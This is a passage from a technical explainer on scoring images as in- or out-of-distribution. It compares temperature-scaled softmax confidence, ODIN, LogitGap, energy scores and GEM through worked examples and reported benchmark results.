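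Morteza and Li's classifier is perfectly calibrated, yet it is most confident where there is almost no ID data. Only about 3 in 100,000 ID inputs lie below −6 or above 6, so a calibration check would rarely include one. A classifier that ignores the image and always returns the class frequencies is also calibrated, but it gives every input the same score. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work on disease detection as evidence that methods useful for calibrating ID confidence do not work for OOD detection.

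### What temperature can change

The standard way to adjust a trained classifier's confidence is to divide every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The predicted class stays the same because the largest logit remains the largest.

With two classes, temperature can't change the ranking of inputs. If d is the gap between the logits, then MSP = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), which increases with d at every temperature. Entropy, the Gini coefficient and Gini impurity also depend on d, so their rankings don't change either. In the last example, the second row is the first row at a temperature of 0.2.

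With three classes, the ranking can change. The table compares two images of uncertain origin under the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks.

| Logits for cat, dog, truck | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 | Largest logit minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −9 | 0.731 | 0.447 | 4.0 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.379 | 1.3 |

The first image could be a cat or a dog but is clearly not a truck. The second looks slightly more like a cat than a dog or a truck. At a temperature of 1, the dog logit lowers the first image's MSP considerably, and the truck logit hardly matters because its exponential is close to zero. At a temperature of 10, the very low truck logit makes the first image's MSP higher than it would otherwise be.

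To see which ranking a very high temperature produces, we can use the approximation exp(u) ≈ 1 + u for small u. From the earlier formula,

1/MSP = the sum of exp((z_j − z_max)/T) over all K classes ≈ K − K(z_max − z̄)/T,

where z̄ is the mean of the logits. Inverting this gives

MSP ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T).

At high temperatures, maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks inputs by the largest logit minus the mean logit. As the temperature approaches zero, MSP ranks them by the gap between the two largest logits, because the second-largest logit dominates the softmax sum over the classes other than the top one.

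Entropy and Gini impurity have a different limit. At high temperatures, each probability is approximately (1 + e_i)/K, where e_i = (z_i − z̄)/T. The e_i add up to zero, so their first-order effects cancel and the squares determine the result. If V is the variance of the logits, the average of (z_i − z̄)², then

entropy ≈ log K − V/(2T²)

Gini impurity ≈ 1 − 1/K − V/(KT²).

Both therefore rank inputs by the variance, and a high variance suggests that an input is familiar. The Gini coefficient, which adds up the differences between pairs of probabilities, ranks inputs by the average difference between pairs of logits.

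These limits can rank two images in opposite orders. Suppose one image has logits (3, −1.5, −1.5) and another has logits (2, 2, −4). The largest logit is 3 above the mean for the first image and 2 above it for the second, but the variances are 4.5 and 8. At a temperature of 1, MSP and entropy both rank the first image as more familiar. At a temperature of 10, MSP still does, but the entropies are 1.074 and 1.065, so entropy ranks the second image, which is tied between two classes, as slightly more familiar. Raising the temperature before computing the entropy can therefore make an image score as more familiar because it is very unlike one of the classes.

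The temperature that gives well-calibrated probabilities may not be the one that best separates ID from OOD inputs. Engineers calibrate a classifier by choosing T so that its confidence matches its accuracy on labelled ID images. At a temperature of 1,000, a ten-class classifier gives almost every image an MSP close to 10%, which is useless as an estimate of accuracy but can still separate ID from OOD images well.

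### ODIN

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, which combines such temperatures with a small change to the image. ODIN computes how the MSP would respond to a change in each pixel and moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the MSP. It then runs the altered image through the network and uses the new MSP as the score. The alteration is meant to raise the score more for ID images than for OOD images.

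They tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 on two kinds of image classifier, a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet. The table gives their results with cropped images from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data.

| Network and training data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.8% | 17.3% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
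| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 23.4% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 43.9% | 82.0% | 90.8% |

The gains are large, especially for the DenseNet, but the comparison changes both the temperature and the image, so it doesn't measure the gain from temperature scaling alone, which needs only the logits. Altering the image also requires the network's gradients and a second pass through the network.

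ODIN also had the advantage of being tuned on OOD images. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and chose the temperature and the size of the pixel changes that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. They report that the choice of OOD images for tuning appeared to be unimportant, but the method still requires some. In a 2025 comparison on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN did worse than plain MSP, with an average FPR95 of 63.8% compared with 37.2%.

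### LogitGap

That comparison appears in Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which proposes a score called LogitGap. In its basic form, it is the largest logit minus the average of all the others:

LogitGap = the sum of (z_max − z_j) over the other K − 1 classes, divided by K − 1.

Including the largest logit in the average changes only a constant factor, so

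LogitGap = K/(K − 1) × (z_max − z̄).

For a fixed set of classes, basic LogitGap therefore ranks inputs the same way as MSP at a very high temperature, but has no temperature to choose.

On the CIFAR-10 classifier, ID images had a largest logit of 9.02 on average, and their other logits averaged −0.12. For OOD images of house numbers, the values were 5.51 and 0.84. LogitGap uses both differences, the lower largest logits and the higher other logits of the OOD images. It would be 9.14 for the average ID image and 4.67 for the average house number. At a temperature of 1,000, the corresponding MSP values would be 0.1008 and 0.1004.

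The full method averages only over the N largest logits, because the least likely classes add mostly noise. GEN drops them for a similar reason. If N is 2, the score is the gap between the two largest logits, which is the low-temperature limit of MSP, and if N is K, it is the high-temperature limit. Liang and colleagues usually set N to 20% of the classes. In a second version, they choose N using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD examples, which they make by mixing the features of those images and adding noise. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, values of N between 20% and 50% of the classes worked well.

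They also present a theorem comparing LogitGap with MSP on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP can classify an image by measuring its similarity to each class name, and these similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, serve as the logits. The theorem states that LogitGap accepts no more OOD inputs than MSP if the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With a thousand classes, the temperature would have to exceed 1,998 to meet this condition, and at such temperatures the two scores already rank inputs similarly.

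A small example with three classes contradicts the theorem. The required temperature for three classes is above 4, and the example uses 5. Every ID image has logits of (0.95, 0, 0), and every OOD image has logits of (1, 1, −1).

| | Logits | LogitGap | MSP at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | 0.95, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.3768 |
| OOD images | 1, 1, −1 | 1.00 | 0.3745 |

MSP separates the ID and OOD images perfectly, while any LogitGap threshold that accepts the ID images also accepts all the OOD images. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which needs a stronger condition than the one in the theorem. If λ is the threshold on MSP, the step requires T(λ − 1/K) ≥ 2(K − 1)λ. For logits between −1 and 1, the left side is less than 2λ for any attainable MSP, so the condition never holds.

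The case for LogitGap therefore depends on the experiments, where its gains were modest but covered two very different models. With CLIP and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, LogitGap lowered the average FPR95 from 78.8% for MSP to 75.2% and raised the AUROC from 77.2% to 79.2%. The three OOD datasets contained photographs of objects outside those classes. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 37.2% to 34.9%.

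Liang and colleagues argue that softmax loses information about the size of the logits. Their example is two predictions with logits (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which both have an MSP of 0.70. But LogitGap also gives them almost the same score, 1.540 and 1.543. As with MSP, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change LogitGap, so (1, 0, 0) and (101, 100, 100) get the same score. It does preserve the size of the gaps between logits, which softmax compresses when the MSP is close to 1.

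### The largest logit and the energy score

Two other scores keep the level. One is the maximum logit, z_max, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed as a better baseline for classifiers with many classes, without claiming that it was mathematically new. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but a large difference on the 365 scene categories of Places365.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu and colleagues define the energy of an input, at a temperature of 1, as

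E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

A low energy suggests an in-distribution input, so the score is −E(x), which is the log-sum-exp of the logits. The score is 4.13 for the cat photograph from the first section and 2.05 for the airplane. For logits of (1, 0, 0) and (101, 100, 100), the scores are 1.55 and 101.55.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives a simple relation between the three scores:

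log MSP = z_max − log-sum-exp.

For the cat, this is 4 − 4.13 = −0.13, and exp(−0.13) is about 0.876, as before. Liu and colleagues use this relation to argue against MSP. The largest logit and the log-sum-exp both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs.

The relation also shows how the energy score treats uncertainty. Rearranged, it gives

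log-sum-exp = z_max + log(1/MSP).

If two inputs have the same largest logit, the one with the lower MSP gets the higher energy score. For example, logits of (4, 4, −1) give 4.70 and logits of (4, −1, −1) give 4.01, so the image tied between two classes looks more familiar under the energy score and less familiar under MSP. This could help with images that fit two similar dog breeds, but it could also raise the score of an OOD image that moderately resembles many classes. The energy score exceeds the largest logit by −log MSP, which lies between 0 and log K. When the classifier is confident, this difference is close to 0, so the energy score and the largest logit should rank inputs almost identically.

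On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% for MSP to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six datasets. On textures, the FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% but the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, so the ranking was better near the usual threshold and worse elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, and the average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

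Liang and colleagues' comparison gives different results for CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over three OOD datasets for CLIP and six for the ResNet-50.

| Score | CLIP, ImageNet: FPR95 | CLIP, ImageNet: AUROC | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10: FPR95 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.8% | 77.2% | 37.2% | 89.8% |
| Largest logit | 77.5% | 77.0% | 48.2% | 89.9% |
| Energy | 81.6% | 74.8% | 48.3% | 90.0% |
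| LogitGap | 75.2% | 79.2% | 34.9% | 90.6% |

On the ResNet-50, the largest logit and the energy score had nearly the same AUROC as MSP but an FPR95 about 11 points higher. The two scores gave almost equal results, as expected for a confident classifier. The energy score's FPR95 was 18 points lower than MSP's on one CIFAR-10 classifier and 11 points higher on another, so an engineer can't assume that raw logits will help.

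Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combine the largest logit with several of the next largest in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, choosing how many for each model. They report an FPR95 6.73% lower on ImageNet-1K than with the largest logit alone. Like LogitGap, their method gains from using logits other than the largest.

### Whether energy measures familiarity

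Liu and colleagues claim that the energy score, unlike MSP, is aligned with the density of the inputs. Part of their argument concerns training. If a training step moved the logits directly against the derivatives of the loss, the log-sum-exp would change in proportion to

p_y − (p₁² + … + p_K²),

where y is the correct class. For the cat photograph, this is 0.876 − 0.781 = 0.095. It is never negative when the classifier's top choice is correct, so training tends to raise the energy score of the ID images that it gets right. This explains why the score can work, but it doesn't make the score equal to the density.

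Morteza and Li show the difference with their two normal distributions. The logits −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2 produce the correct class probabilities. Adding x²/2 to both logits gives 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which produce the same probabilities because both logits change by the same amount. The two classifiers therefore have the same training loss and the same MSP on every input, but their energy scores differ.

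| x | Energy score, curved logits | Energy score, straight logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 6 | −8.00 | 10.00 |

With the curved logits, the energy score equals the logarithm of the density plus a constant, so it ranks inputs perfectly. The score instead rises steadily with distance from the centre if the logits are straight, as a single linear layer would produce. The loss does not favour the first classifier over the second.

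Morteza and Li therefore compute the energy from distances instead of the network's logits. Their score, GEM, fits a normal distribution to the final features of each training class, so it needs the training images but no retraining. On CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 was 57.0%, compared with 73.6% for the ordinary energy score. Despite GEM's better theoretical basis, its FPR95 was worse on CIFAR-10, at 37.2% compared with 33.0%, although its AUROC was higher.

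### Logit scores along the ray

Far along a ray, the largest logit is approximately α times the largest slope. The log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, so it grows at the same rate. If the largest slope is positive, both scores increase without limit, so the most distant inputs score as the most familiar.

If all the slopes are negative, every logit falls and both scores correctly flag the input as suspect, even though MSP still tends to 1. The three sets of logits in the table give the same probabilities at each value of a, so all three have an MSP of 0.665 at a = 1 and 0.993 at a = 5.

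| Logits | Largest logit, a = 1 | Largest logit, a = 5 | Energy score, a = 1 | Energy score, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, a, 0 | 2 | 10 | 2.41 | 10.01 |
| 0, −a, −2a | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| −a, −2a, −3a | −1 | −5 | −0.59 | −4.99 |

Growth is more likely in a trained network. Pearce and colleagues found that the last layer's weight vectors come close to an even arrangement, in which they sum to zero. The slopes of the logits then also sum to zero, so the largest slope must be positive unless all of them are zero.

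In such a network, the mean logit is the same for every input, so the largest logit ranks inputs exactly as basic LogitGap and high-temperature MSP do. Real networks only approximate this. On Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, the average of all ten logits was between 0.8 and 1.3 for the ID images and four OOD datasets, while the average largest logit ranged from 5.5 to 9.0. The largest logit there thus mostly reflects the size of the gaps between logits, which temperature can also recover, and only slightly reflects their overall level, which the softmax discards.

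Neither changing the temperature nor scoring the raw logits can correct feature overlap, because inputs with the same final features have the same logits. Deliberately manipulating an image can also defeat such scores, as Fort (2022) showed in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*.
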